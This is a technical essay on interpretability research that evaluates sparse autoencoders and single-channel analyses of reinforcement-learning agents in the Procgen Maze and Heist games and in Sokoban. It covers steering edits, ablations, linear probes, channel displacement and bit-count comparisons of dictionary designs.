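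The number of training levels affects the choice of agent for an SAE study. The maze agent trained on 100,000 levels, while the easy version of the standard Procgen generalisation test allows only 200. If a shared dictionary gives unreadable latents on an agent trained on 200 levels, the cause may be the agent's features rather than the dictionary.

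## What shared dictionaries found in Procgen agents

SAEs are worth training on an agent only if they reveal something that its individual channels don't. Mini and colleagues found and edited a maze agent's goal representation by inspecting single channels, so their result is the baseline for judging SAEs here.

### Cheese channels in a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained this agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes walked to it and sometimes to the corner. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

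Mini and colleagues first checked whether they could predict if the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the paths to the two split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the predictions even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the agent seems to react to cheese that is visually close. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), also without SAEs, reports features for walls and paths in a maze agent, and the same pull towards the top right.

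Mini and colleagues found the eleven cheese-tracking channels by looking at all 128. Raising one activation in channel 55, or one in each of the eleven, often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner and less well in larger mazes. They removed the cheese from the maze when measuring success rates, so the averages don't show how well the edit works when real cheese is present, although the agent did ignore real cheese in some of their examples.

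A "cheese vector" is the difference between the agent's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. Over 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. For a similar vector for the top-right corner, adding it attracted the agent to the corner and subtracting it had no effect. So these vectors can't simply be added to strengthen a goal and subtracted to weaken it.

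The cheese vector has 16 × 16 × 128 numbers, the same shape as an atom in a flattened SAE. A shared dictionary would instead need one cheese atom of 128 numbers, which a researcher could remove wherever the cheese was. Because the L1 penalty favours combined atoms, the dictionary should also merge the eleven channels into one latent unless they vary separately. Mini and colleagues didn't train an SAE, so this is a prediction.

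### A game with several targets

The SAE evidence comes from another Procgen game, Heist. *EnvGen* (2024) describes the agent's goal as stealing a gem behind three colour-coded locks, which open only in a fixed order. The keys come in the order blue, green, red, and simpler levels have fewer of them.

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examines how an agent represents these targets and switches between them. Its author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes a degree with Shock on interpreting reinforcement-learning models. The agent has five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, like the network in *Understanding RL Vision*. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. A network this small did not learn a successful policy on a fixed set of levels. The final agent averaged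 a reward of 9.99.

The agent usually kept to the fixed order even in mazes without locks, where it could walk straight to anything. In these mazes, it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

The Cape Town researchers built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm to see how the network distinguishes the targets. The agent walked through it once, and at every step they swapped in each of the three keys and the gem, giving four observations that differed only in that object. They averaged each channel over all positions. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. Over the walk, the four curves for a channel ran almost parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 in the layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

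The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the agent takes the same steps in all four cases. Its movement changes the feature map whatever the object is, and that alone would make the curves rise and fall together. The gaps between the curves reflect the object's identity, but correlation ignores constant gaps.

If the level of activation encodes the target, adding a constant to the activations should change the target. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm, by adding the same number to every channel at every position of a layer. Without this change, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to conv4a made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. It could still find its way through the maze. Vectors like those of Mini and colleagues steered this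 agent far less precisely.

The switch from blue to green is consistent with activations rising as the agent completes its objectives, since green comes after blue. The red key doesn't fit this pattern, because it comes last but needs a negative offset. The researchers are unsure why and suggest some kind of wraparound. The order also differs between layers. In conv2a, +0.30 produced the red key 75% of the time, and in conv1a the best offset produced the gem 50% of the time. An offset of 4.8 on 32 channels adds a vector of length 27 at every position, including walls, so the agent may be reacting to something other than a later stage of the game. The researchers caution that the offsets may not use the mechanism by which the agent normally picks its target.

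### Regions still to visit

The clearest result is that strongly negative activations in single channels of conv4a follow the corridors that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to nearly zero. Over one episode, the mean of channel 18 rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The researchers call this pattern spatial gating.

The researchers set activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross-shaped maze. Nothing blocked those arms, but the agent went to the fourth every time. When the researchers shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed regions regardless of which object they held. By dropping channels one at a time, the researchers found that zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to steer the agent to any arm in every trial. Leaving out just one of these 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

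The same 13 channels repel the agent from each of the four arms tested. This supports one assumption behind a shared dictionary, that the signal means roughly the same thing at different positions, so one set of atoms should be able to describe it. But four arms are a small sample of positions, and the test didn't cover the corners or the border.

The researchers regard zero as a natural value because regions reach it in ordinary play, which makes this edit more convincing than the large offsets. But 13 channels may never all be exactly zero at once in ordinary play. The edit may also erase more than the "still to visit" signal. If the same channels encode the corridors, the agent could be avoiding an arm because it no longer detects a path there. A cleaner test would use resampling, as in the maze study, and replace the arm's activations with those the same arm produces after the agent has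 collected its object. This would keep the walls and corridors and remove only the reason to go there.

### The SAEs and what happened when researchers patched them

A channel that responds to all four objects looks polysemantic. If the network stores the objects as separate directions in superposition, an SAE should be able to recover a latent for each. The Cape Town researchers expected this at first and trained SAEs to check.

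The SAEs follow the InceptionV1 recipe with an expansion factor of 4, which gives 128 latents for 32 channels. The layers conv3a and conv4a each have five SAEs, trained with different seeds so that the results don't depend on a single one.

| | conv3a | conv4a |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained | 5 | 5 |
| Recovered return | 102% | 99.6% |
| Explained variance | near 100% | near 100% |
| Latents specific to one object | none reported | none reported |

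The 102% can't be relative to the average of 9.99, because that would make 10.19, more than the 10 points a gem is worth. The agent must have averaged at most 9.8 in the comparison, presumably on a different sample of levels, or the researchers measured performance in some other way. A 2% difference is small enough to be chance, and the SAEs evidently preserved what the agent needs to play.

To find out what individual latents do, the researchers used a maze with all four objects at the ends of different arms. They set one latent at a single position to a range of values and recorded which object the agent went for at each value, then did the same with the original channels. A single latent or channel could send the agent to different objects depending on its value. This was also true of the 37 most successful latents of conv4a, none of which specialised in the blue key or the gem.

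The researchers conclude that the lack of specialised channels is a real property of the network and not a sign of polysemanticity. They say the main weakness of the patches is that most successful ones needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they show more about how the later layers respond to extreme inputs than about how the agent chooses a target in play. The researchers base the causal claim on the zeroed regions instead, which seems right.

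The near-perfect explained variance doesn't show whether the SAEs could have found separate latents if the network had separate directions, because the researchers' summary gives no L0, the average number of latents used at each position. If L0 were 3, an explained variance near 100% would mean that the SAE had found a very compact description of the layer. If L0 were 30, the same figure would mean almost nothing, because 32 channels never need more than 32 atoms. Taufeeque and colleagues fixed L0 with TopK on the Sokoban agent, so their requirement of more than 90% explained variance at least applies to a known number of latents.

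A high L0 would also explain why patching latents and patching channels gave similar results. The SAE's 128 latents are more than enough to copy all 32 channels, and patching a copy of a channel is the same experiment as patching the channel. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that the encoding is fundamental to the network, but an SAE that only copied the channels would produce it too. Comparing the atoms with the channel axes would show whether the SAE did this.

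### Why a linear dictionary cannot split a code by size

Suppose the SAEs were sparse and didn't copy. If the researchers' account is right, the latents *still* couldn't have specialised. Let $v$ be a direction in channel space, and suppose that object $e$ produces the activation

$$x = x_0 + s_e\,v, \qquad s_1 < s_2 < s_3 < s_4,$$

so that the objects differ only in the size of one number. A ReLU latent with encoder weights $w$ and bias $b$ then has the value

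$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_e\,(w \cdot v) + b + w \cdot x_0\big).$$

As $s_e$ grows, the expression inside the ReLU only rises or only falls, so it crosses zero at most once. A latent can be active for only the largest value or only the smallest. But a latent that is active for the second value is also active for the first or the third, so no latent can single out either of the two middle objects.

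Using several latents instead of one wouldn't lower the training loss either. One atom along $v$ reconstructs the differences between all four objects, and splitting its latent's value among several copies of the atom leaves the sum of the values, and thus the L1 penalty, unchanged.

The size account therefore predicts the absence of specialised latents. This absence is evidence for the size account only to the extent that the rival account, separate directions, predicts something else. If the SAE is sparse and reconstructs well, it should separate directions that differ clearly, so the absence would be some evidence for the size account. If the SAE has a high L0, it may not separate them, and both accounts then predict the same result.

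The channel averages don't decide between the accounts, though at first they seem to. In this invented example, two channels respond to the four objects under two different codes:

| Object | Code by size | Code by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Green key | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Red key | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Gem | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |

Channel 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both columns. In both, every channel responds to every object at a different level, which is the pattern the Cape Town researchers found. But in the last column the four vectors point in four different directions, so a dictionary could give each its own atom. Seeing this difference requires looking at both channels together.

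One could test this by taking the four activation vectors at the object's position for each step in the T-shaped maze, subtracting their mean, and computing how much of the remaining variance lies along a single direction. That share is 100% for the code by size and 80% for the invented code by direction, and the latter could be far lower with 32 channels. The existing observations would be enough for this test, without an SAE.

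The study's linear probes don't settle the matter either. They identified the current target with 96.6% accuracy from conv2a, 99.3% from conv3a and 97.6% from conv4a, which might suggest a separate direction for each target. But a probe that chooses between four classes can read them all off a single number. If the objects have sizes $s = 1, 2, 3, 4$, the scores

$$\text{score}_e(s) = e\,s - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

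are linear in $s$, and the highest one always belongs to the correct object. A probe for "green key or not" would be more informative, because on a single line it can only set one threshold and has to put the green key on the same side as one of its neighbours.

A histogram of an SAE latent's values with a separate peak for each object would support the idea that the network encodes the target by activation size. Looking only at the frames where the latent is most active would show one object and wrongly suggest that the latent is specialised for it. Gorton's practice of sampling examples from the whole range of activations guards against this mistake.

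### A target that depends on the whole map

A channel's mean can change because its activations change in size or because the number of active positions changes. For example, a mean of −5 can come from −5 at every position, or from −20 at a quarter of them and 0 elsewhere. The Cape Town researchers describe the gating signal as covering the regions the agent has yet to visit, and this area shrinks as the agent collects objects. Some of the apparent change in activation size may therefore be a change in how many positions are strongly negative.

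In that case, no single position's vector needs to encode the current target. Each vector might only mark its position as "still to visit", and later layers could compute the target from the size and shape of the marked region. Because the order of the keys is fixed, the amount of maze left almost determines which target comes next, so the network may never have needed a separate code for each target. This would also help explain why vectors built from single objects steered the agent less well than a shift of the whole layer.

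A pointwise atom can't represent such an arrangement at any sparsity or expansion factor. Even a perfect shared dictionary would give a "still to visit" latent that means the same thing for all four targets. Setting that latent at one position would move the agent around without revealing how the agent tells the keys apart.

Larger atoms don't obviously help. The marked regions follow the corridors, which differ in every level, and a 3 × 3 atom covers only a short piece of a corridor. An SAE on the whole map could have an atom for an entire region, but with an unlimited supply of mazes it would need a new one for almost every layout. It seems more practical to keep the shared dictionary and analyse the latent maps it produces. For instance, one could compare how well the current target is predicted by the number of positions where a latent is active and by the latent's largest value. If the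 count predicts better, the arrangement of the activations matters more than their size.

The researchers discovered the gating by following channel averages over whole episodes, and they note that SAEs and probes had not revealed these shifts. An SAE trains on shuffled vectors, which removes the order of the frames, but researchers can still run the trained SAE on an episode and plot each latent step by step. They could also check how many latents it takes to repel the agent from an arm. If two or three latents have the same effect as the 13 channels, the dictionary provides a simpler description of the signal, even though none of its latents stands for a key.

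### Why the two agents might differ

The Cape Town researchers suggest that an agent with one goal can have dedicated channels, like those for cheese, while an agent with several goals reuses the same channels for all of them. The idea is plausible, but the two agents differ in much more than the number of goals. The maze agent has 15 convolutional layers and 128 channels at the layer in question, and was trained on 100,000 levels. The Heist agent has 5 layers and 32 channels, and was trained on unlimited levels. A network with a quarter of the channels is more likely to share them, whatever its goals. Oozeer and colleagues trained the same simplified network on both Maze and Heist for their bilinear agents, and comparing such agents would isolate the effect of the game much better.

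The Heist agent has specialised channels in its first layer. In conv1a, five channels each detect the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. A probe on the whole of conv1a identified the current target only 20% of the time, even though it could have used these channels. Perhaps the probe trained badly on such a large layer, or perhaps detecting a key is easier than determining whether it is the current target. In either case, the network represents the objects separately before it combines them, but the researchers trained SAEs only on conv3a and conv4a. Training SAEs on conv1a and conv2a would show whether a shared dictionary can find object latents in this agent at all. If it found them there but not in conv3a, with the same settings and a similar L0, the case that the encoding really changes would be much stronger.

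The experiments covered one game and one architecture, and most of the results come from a single checkpoint. The gating persisted at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels drifted. The list of 13 channels therefore describes only one set of weights, while the link between negative activations and unvisited corridors seems to be a more stable property of the agent.

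## What a shared dictionary found in a Sokoban agent

The SAEs trained on the Heist agent found no latents specific to one object, but without knowing their L0, it is hard to tell whether they could have. Taufeeque and colleagues fixed the number of active latents in advance for their Sokoban agent, and scored latents, single channels and linear probes against the same labels. Single channels scored higher than latents on six of seven features. Later work on the same agent explained much of its planning without a learned dictionary.

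### The agent

The network is a DRC(3,3), or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design by Guez and colleagues. It runs its three 32-channel ConvLSTM layers in order three times per time step, with the last layer's output feeding back into the first. About 0.8 million of its 1.29 million parameters are in the fully connected layer after the flattening.

Each ConvLSTM layer updates a memory $c$ and a hidden state $h$ with four gates:

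$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

Each gate sums convolutions of the encoded image, the preceding layer's hidden state and its own layer's previous hidden state, then squashes the sum to between 0 and 1 for $f$ and $j$, and between −1 and 1 for $i$ and $o$. A channel of the hidden state can therefore be positive or negative, and the agent uses both signs.

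The agent trained for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 99.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty and 76.6% of medium ones. On the medium levels, its success rate rose to 81.3% when it received the first observation for six extra steps before moving.

The hidden state also contains a plan that a dictionary could find. A linear probe on all three layers at one square predicts which direction, if any, a box will next move from that square, with an F1 score of 86.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the probe identifies).

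### Seven features in latents and channels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each layer, treating the 32 hidden-state values at each square as one sample. They searched over $k$ = 4, 8, 12 and 16, expansion factors of 16, 32 and 64, and five learning rates. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and whose latents looked interpretable on visual inspection. The latents they report come from a last-layer SAE with $k = 8$. All the latent numbers they give are below 512, the dictionary size at an expansion factor of 16, so this SAE probably used that factor.

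The table gives precision, recall and F1 in percent. The first four features are the agent's next move. "Unsolved" covers boxes that aren't on a target and targets without a box, and "solved" covers targets with a box on them.

| Feature | Channel precision | Channel recall | Channel F1 | Latent precision | Latent recall | Latent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 95.7 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 76.2 | 84.1 |
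| Down | 98.4 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| Left | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 76.2 |
| Right | 97.0 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 85.8 |
| Target | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved | 94.9 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Solved | 91.6 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.6 |

For the four moves, the latents' F1 was on average 5.9 points lower than the channels'. Linear probes on all the channels scored about the same as the best single channel, for example 91.9 for down, 85.0 for left and 92.2 for right. The gap between latents and channels was much smaller for the other three features, and the target latent scored 0.2 points higher than its channel. A revision of the paper left all these scores unchanged.

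One channel is positive for "unsolved" squares and negative for "solved" ones. This is the code $h = f_1 - f_2$ from the discussion of superposition, and it causes no interference here because a square can't be both at once. Latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs two to represent this channel. But an SAE that only copies its input would also give each channel one latent for positive values and one for negative values, so these two latents aren't evidence that the SAE found anything new.

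The moves are a different kind of feature. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which studies the same trained network, shows that each of the four move channels is active across the whole board when the agent is about to make that move. The network spreads this signal across the board by max pooling. In a shared dictionary with $k = 8$, the next move therefore takes up one of the eight latents allowed at each of the 100 squares.

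This could explain the latents' main weakness, which is low recall. Across the four moves, the latents averaged 1.5 points higher precision than the channels but 11 points lower recall. When a latent fires, it is usually right, but it doesn't fire at many squares where it should. At a busy square, TopK may drop it because eight other latents are stronger. The SAE may also have divided "left" among several latents that each cover some of the squares, as large SAEs often do. A probe trained on all the latents would help distinguish these explanations, because it could recombine a divided feature but could not recover one that TopK had dropped.

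The gap between the "left" channel and the latent may also come from the threshold above which the channel counts as active. Raising it would presumably increase the channel's precision and lower its recall, and might bring them close to the latent's precision of 96.1 and recall of 63.2. Comparing the precision-recall curves would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of threshold.

### Features one square away

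The target latent fires one square above each target, as does the channel it resembles. Taufeeque and colleagues corrected for this offset before computing the scores in the table. Without the correction, the latent would match a target only where another target lies directly below it, so its F1 would be close to zero instead of 98.0, and a researcher scoring latents automatically would discard it.

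*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* measured such displacements in this agent by predicting each channel's activations from 17 labelled features, such as boxes, targets and future moves. The paper tried shifting the features by up to two squares in each direction and kept the shift with the lowest error. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 71 were displaced. In 70 of these, the activations lie above the square they describe, to its left, or both, nearly always by a single square.

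The encoder's two layers of unevenly padded 4 × 4 filters are a likely cause. With the usual split of the padding, row $i$ of the first layer's output depends on image rows $i-1$ to $i+2$, and row $i$ of the second layer's output depends on image rows $i-2$ to $i+4$. The second window is centred on row $i+1$, so an object tends to appear one row too high and, for the same reason, one column too far to the left. Later filters have separate weights for each neighbour and can compensate for the shift, so training does not penalize the agent for channels that are misaligned with the board.

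An overlay of the target latent on the game would highlight four empty squares. The latent could be marking the targets with a displacement, or it could be marking free squares above targets. The second reading is plausible because a box has to be on the square above a target before the player can push it down onto the target. In this layout, both features have exactly the same map. Telling them apart requires levels where the square above the target is a wall. If the latent still fires there, it just marks the target.

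The displacement also affects experiments that edit one position at a time. Removing a target from the agent's representation requires an edit one square above the target, and an edit at the target's own square would probably do little. In standard levels, the shifted position is always inside the grid, because the outer ring of wall keeps targets and boxes off the edge.

The channels' different displacements also cause a problem for a shared dictionary, because the 32 numbers at one position mostly describe a 2 × 2 block of squares rather than a single square. For example, the "target" and "unsolved" channels respond to the same empty target at two different positions, so no pointwise atom can combine them. Shifting every channel back by its measured displacement before training would fix most of this without larger atoms.

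### A plan in single channels

Four of the researchers who trained the SAEs wrote *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They sorted all 96 channels into groups by hand.

| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will be pushed from this square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the player will leave this square |
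| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions |
| Next action at the player's square | 4 | The next move |
| Next action everywhere | 4 | The next move, pooled over the board |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

They call the first three groups path channels. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from that square when one is there. Some channels best predict the next ten or so moves, and others best predict later ones. Having both kinds lets the agent plan to push one box right from a square and, much later, another box down from the same square. The "down" plan stays in a long-term channel until the first push is over.

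To test whether the plan depends on these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. This removes memory but keeps activations close to their normal range. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels.

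They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and compared the success rates with those of the earlier linear probes.

| What the edit used | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action everywhere | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
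| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The advantage over the box probe is within the margins of error, but the advantage over the agent probe is large. The researchers' explanation is that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. SAEs could have the same problem, because an atom that merges two correlated channels lowers the training loss whether or not the agent uses them together. The comparison of latents and channels measured only prediction, so it can't show whether this happened.

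### Kernels that extend a path

The path channels represent the agent's plan. To find out how the agent builds it, the researchers examined the 3 × 3 filters that connect these channels.

The encoder starts by activating a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player. The recurrent filters then extend these fragments. In simplified form, with $R$ for the "box right" channel, $D$ for "box down" and $\phi$ for the effect of the gates, the update is

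$$R_{i,j} \leftarrow \phi\big(w_1 R_{i,j-1} + w_2 R_{i,j+1} + w_3 D_{i-1,j} + w_4 D_{i,j+1} + \dots\big).$$

The first term extends the plan forwards from the box. A box pushed right from square $(i, j-1)$ lands on $(i,j)$, so the plan continues to the right from there. The second term extends the plan backwards from the target. If the plan has a box going right from $(i,j+1)$, pushing the box right from $(i,j)$ gets it there. The third and fourth terms do the same for paths that turn a corner. The weights for straight paths are larger than those for turns, so the agent's plans tend to keep going in one direction.

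At walls, the path channels get negative values, which the same filters pass back along the path. This weakens a dead-end route until an alternative takes over. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive in cases from 512 levels. The neighbouring part of the plan then kept its activation 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values have other uses there. For example, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest one wins.

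The extension filters and the competition also appear in four other networks trained from different seeds. The account is still incomplete. For instance, it doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

Pointwise atoms are enough to describe a box-pushing plan in this network. A plan to push a box six squares to the right is six active squares in one channel, and the filters extend, weaken or redirect it square by square. The relation between neighbouring squares is in the filter weights, which the researchers could read without training a dictionary. An earlier version of their paper lists SAEs among the methods that hadn't worked well on this network, along with pruning and an automated search for circuits.

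An SAE with 3 × 3 atoms would probably learn pieces of path instead, because the L1 penalty favours them just as it favours "horizontal wall" atoms. Pieces of path would be less misleading than pieces of wall, because the agent itself assembles the paths, but they would still be a clumsy description. Four pointwise atoms cover the four directions, whereas pairs of successive pushes would need 12 atoms, even without counting reversals, and none of the 12 would represent the rule that produces them all.

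### Boards larger than the training grid

The ConvLSTM layers can run on a grid of any size, and only the fully connected head restricts the agent to 10 × 10 grids. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the head with their position-free next-move probes, pooled over the board. The replacement has 135 parameters instead of roughly 0.8 million, and its action matched the original head's 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels.

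They then tried this version on a public collection of Sokoban levels, without retraining the ConvLSTM layers:

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| At most 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest solved levels had almost four times the area of the training boards, and some had more than four boxes. The falling percentages are hard to interpret because larger levels also tend to be more difficult and the replacement head makes mistakes of its own.

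A cleaner test used zig-zag corridors that differ only in size. The agent solved them up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 on, no matter how many extra thinking steps it had. The later work traced such failures to activations that fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the filters that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve the zig-zags up to 25 × 25, though larger factors can make the plan unstable. So the limit came from path length, and the code for a push was still usable on much bigger boards.

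This is good evidence for the main assumption behind a shared dictionary, that the agent uses the same code at every position. Information about the edge can reach every square of a training board, so the agent could have used a different code at each distance from the edge. If it had, the plan should have broken down in the middle of a large board, at distances that never occurred in training. The solved levels show that it often didn't, but they can't rule out small differences between positions, because the pooled probes tolerate errors at individual squares.

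Separate dictionaries are also impractical for larger boards, because fitting one to each of the 100 training squares leaves none for the eleventh row. A shared dictionary can be applied there immediately, and comparing its F1 scores on 10 × 10 and 15 × 15 boards would test how well its latents generalize. Taufeeque and colleagues tested only probes in this way.

### Why the SAE added so little

The simplest explanation is that there was little superposition to undo. The probes support this for the four moves. If the agent had spread "up" over several channels, a weighted sum of all the channels should have beaten the best single channel, and it didn't. The architecture also favours single channels, because the gates act on each channel separately. The agent doesn't seem short of channels either, since it uses 20 for the four directions a box can move, partly to cover different time horizons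 and partly because copies in successive layers let a plan spread faster.

But this explanation covers only features with a clean channel of their own. The 29 combined path channels mix directions, and 21 more have no label, so over half of the 96 channels could still benefit from being split into separate features. F1 scores overstate how pure even the labelled channels are. The channel with an F1 of 97.8 for targets has values of about 0.75 at targets and about −0.3 where boxes will go later. Its F1 measures only how well it marks targets, so the latent for targets might be cleaner than the channel and still get the same score.

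The channel labels also leave much of the channels' activity unexplained. Predictions from the 17 labelled features had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box-movement channels, or about 44% of the variance. The researchers consider this a lower bound because the labels are yes-or-no features, while the activations change gradually. The SAE explained over 90% of the variance in its layer, but mostly with unnamed latents.

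I think how the features were chosen matters at least as much. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for latents whose maps made sense to a person. Such maps show simple things like targets and moves, which are also the easiest to spot in single channels. The seven features include no box directions, although these are the core of the plan and the same researchers had already trained a probe for them. Either the SAE had no such latents or nobody recognised them by eye. Scoring every latent in the publicly available SAEs against the box-direction labels, with a correction for displacement, would settle this.

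Selecting whole SAEs by eye could have added to the problem. An SAE that copies channels produces maps as clear as the originals, so it may look more interpretable than one that splits a combined channel into unfamiliar parts.

Every feature in the table can be read from a single position, and the channels that outscore the latents are also pointwise, so the shape of the atoms can't explain the latents' lower scores. The shape might explain what the SAE missed, because the displaced channels encode information about one object at different positions. The easiest way to test this would be to realign the channels and retrain the same pointwise SAE. Larger atoms would be worth trying only if that SAE still missed relations between squares that the agent has been shown to use.

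## How to compare the designs fairly

The usual SAE scores measure different things for a shared dictionary and for convolutional atoms, even when both are trained on the same agent.

### What L0 counts

An L0 of 8 means 800 active latents per Sokoban map for a dictionary shared across the map's 100 positions, but only 8 for an SAE on the whole flattened map. For an SAE trained on overlapping 3 × 3 patches, L0 is the number of active latents per patch. Counts of convolutional atoms are the easiest to misread because each atom covers nine positions. If 300 atoms are active on a map, the average is 3 per position, which is lower than the shared dictionary's 8, but about 27 atoms overlap at a typical interior position.

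Explained variance has a similar problem. One active pointwise atom can account for at most 32 of the map's 3,200 numbers, a 3 × 3 atom for 288, and a whole-map atom for all of them. With equal numbers of active latents, larger atoms should therefore reconstruct better whether or not they match anything in the agent. When Fel and colleagues tested blocks of directions, reconstruction improved whenever they used a larger dictionary, more active blocks or larger blocks, so they couldn't use it to rank the designs.

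### Counting bits

Counting active latents per map gives every design the same unit, but ignores how many latents the SAE had to choose from. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a compression scheme and ask how many bits it takes to send its code to someone who has the decoder. If $L_0$ of $D$ latents are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the cost is at most about

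$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The paper's example is a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000. At 7 bits per value, it needs 1,405 bits per token, while the 768 raw activations need 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text has an L0 of 1. The published figure for its description length is 13,993 bits, but that comes from multiplying two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,000 bits, which is still more than the GPT-2 SAE needs, so the lowest L0 doesn't give the shortest description.

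For the Sokoban map, the exact number of possible selections gives a tighter count. A shared dictionary with 512 latents and $k = 8$ chooses 8 of 512 at each position. A convolutional SAE with 512 atoms chooses among 51,200 combinations of atom and placement:

$$100 \log_2 \binom{512}{8} \approx 5{,}662, \qquad \log_2 \binom{51{,}200}{300} \approx 2{,}651.$$

The 300 active atoms are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how many this agent would need. The table uses 7 bits for each latent's value and 8 for each raw channel, because a raw channel's value also has a sign.

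| | Shared, $k = 8$ | 3 × 3 atoms (hypothetical) | Raw channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active values per map | 800 | 300 | 3,200 |
| Bits for which and where | 5,662 | 2,651 | 0 |
| Bits for the values | 5,600 | 2,100 | 25,600 |
| Total bits | 11,262 | 4,751 | 25,600 |

The comparison is fair only at equal reconstruction error. The 3 × 3 design would use fewer bits than the shared dictionary if it reached the same error with fewer than about 780 active latents. If the errors differ, one can add the bits needed to correct the worse reconstruction. Halving the unexplained variance takes up to half a bit per number, or 1,600 bits per map.

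Storing the decoder also takes bits, which one can spread over the maps it describes. With 8-bit weights and a million maps, this adds 0.13 bits per map for the shared dictionary, 1.2 for the 3 × 3 atoms, and about 1,300 for a flattened SAE with 51,200 latents, which stores many whole-board patterns.

Counting bits also discourages some needless combinations. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an SAE that adds a third latent for when two features occur together. Suppose 10% of positions have a box, 10% lie next to a target, and the two are independent. Adding a "box beside target" latent lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the number of bits per position from 0.94 to 0.95. If 8% of positions have both features, adding the latent lowers the number of bits from 0.94 to 0.69, so it is worth including.

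However, a short description isn't necessarily faithful to the agent. The "horizontal wall" atom, for example, could also save bits.

### The signed copy

An SAE that merely copies the channels can reconstruct a feature map perfectly, because any number is the difference between its positive and negative parts:

$$x_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_c).$$

*Identity Crisis* (2019), a study of memorisation in large networks, writes out the weights for the $2C$ latents this takes:

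$$W_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} I & -I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the $C \times C$ identity matrix and all biases are zero. A channel can't be positive and negative at once, so at most $C$ latents are active at a position. With 32 channels, 64 latents give an explained variance of 100% with an L0 of at most 32. Sending this code takes one bit per channel for the sign and seven for the size, exactly as many as sending the raw channels.

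An L1 penalty may or may not prevent this. The copy's penalty is $\sum_c |x_c|$, which lies between $\lVert x \rVert$ and $\sqrt{32}\,\lVert x \rVert$, and no exact code with atoms of length 1 can have a penalty below $\lVert x \rVert$. If each position uses only a few channels, the copy's penalty is already close to this minimum. TopK with $k \ge 32$ does not discourage copying. Gao and colleagues likewise found that their usual trends did not hold when L0 came close to the number of activation dimensions.

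With a smaller $k$, the autoencoder can still copy the $k$ largest channels. On pure Gaussian noise in 32 channels, keeping the 8 largest in absolute value explains roughly 70% of the variance. Real channels vary by different amounts, so keeping the 8 largest should explain more of their variance.

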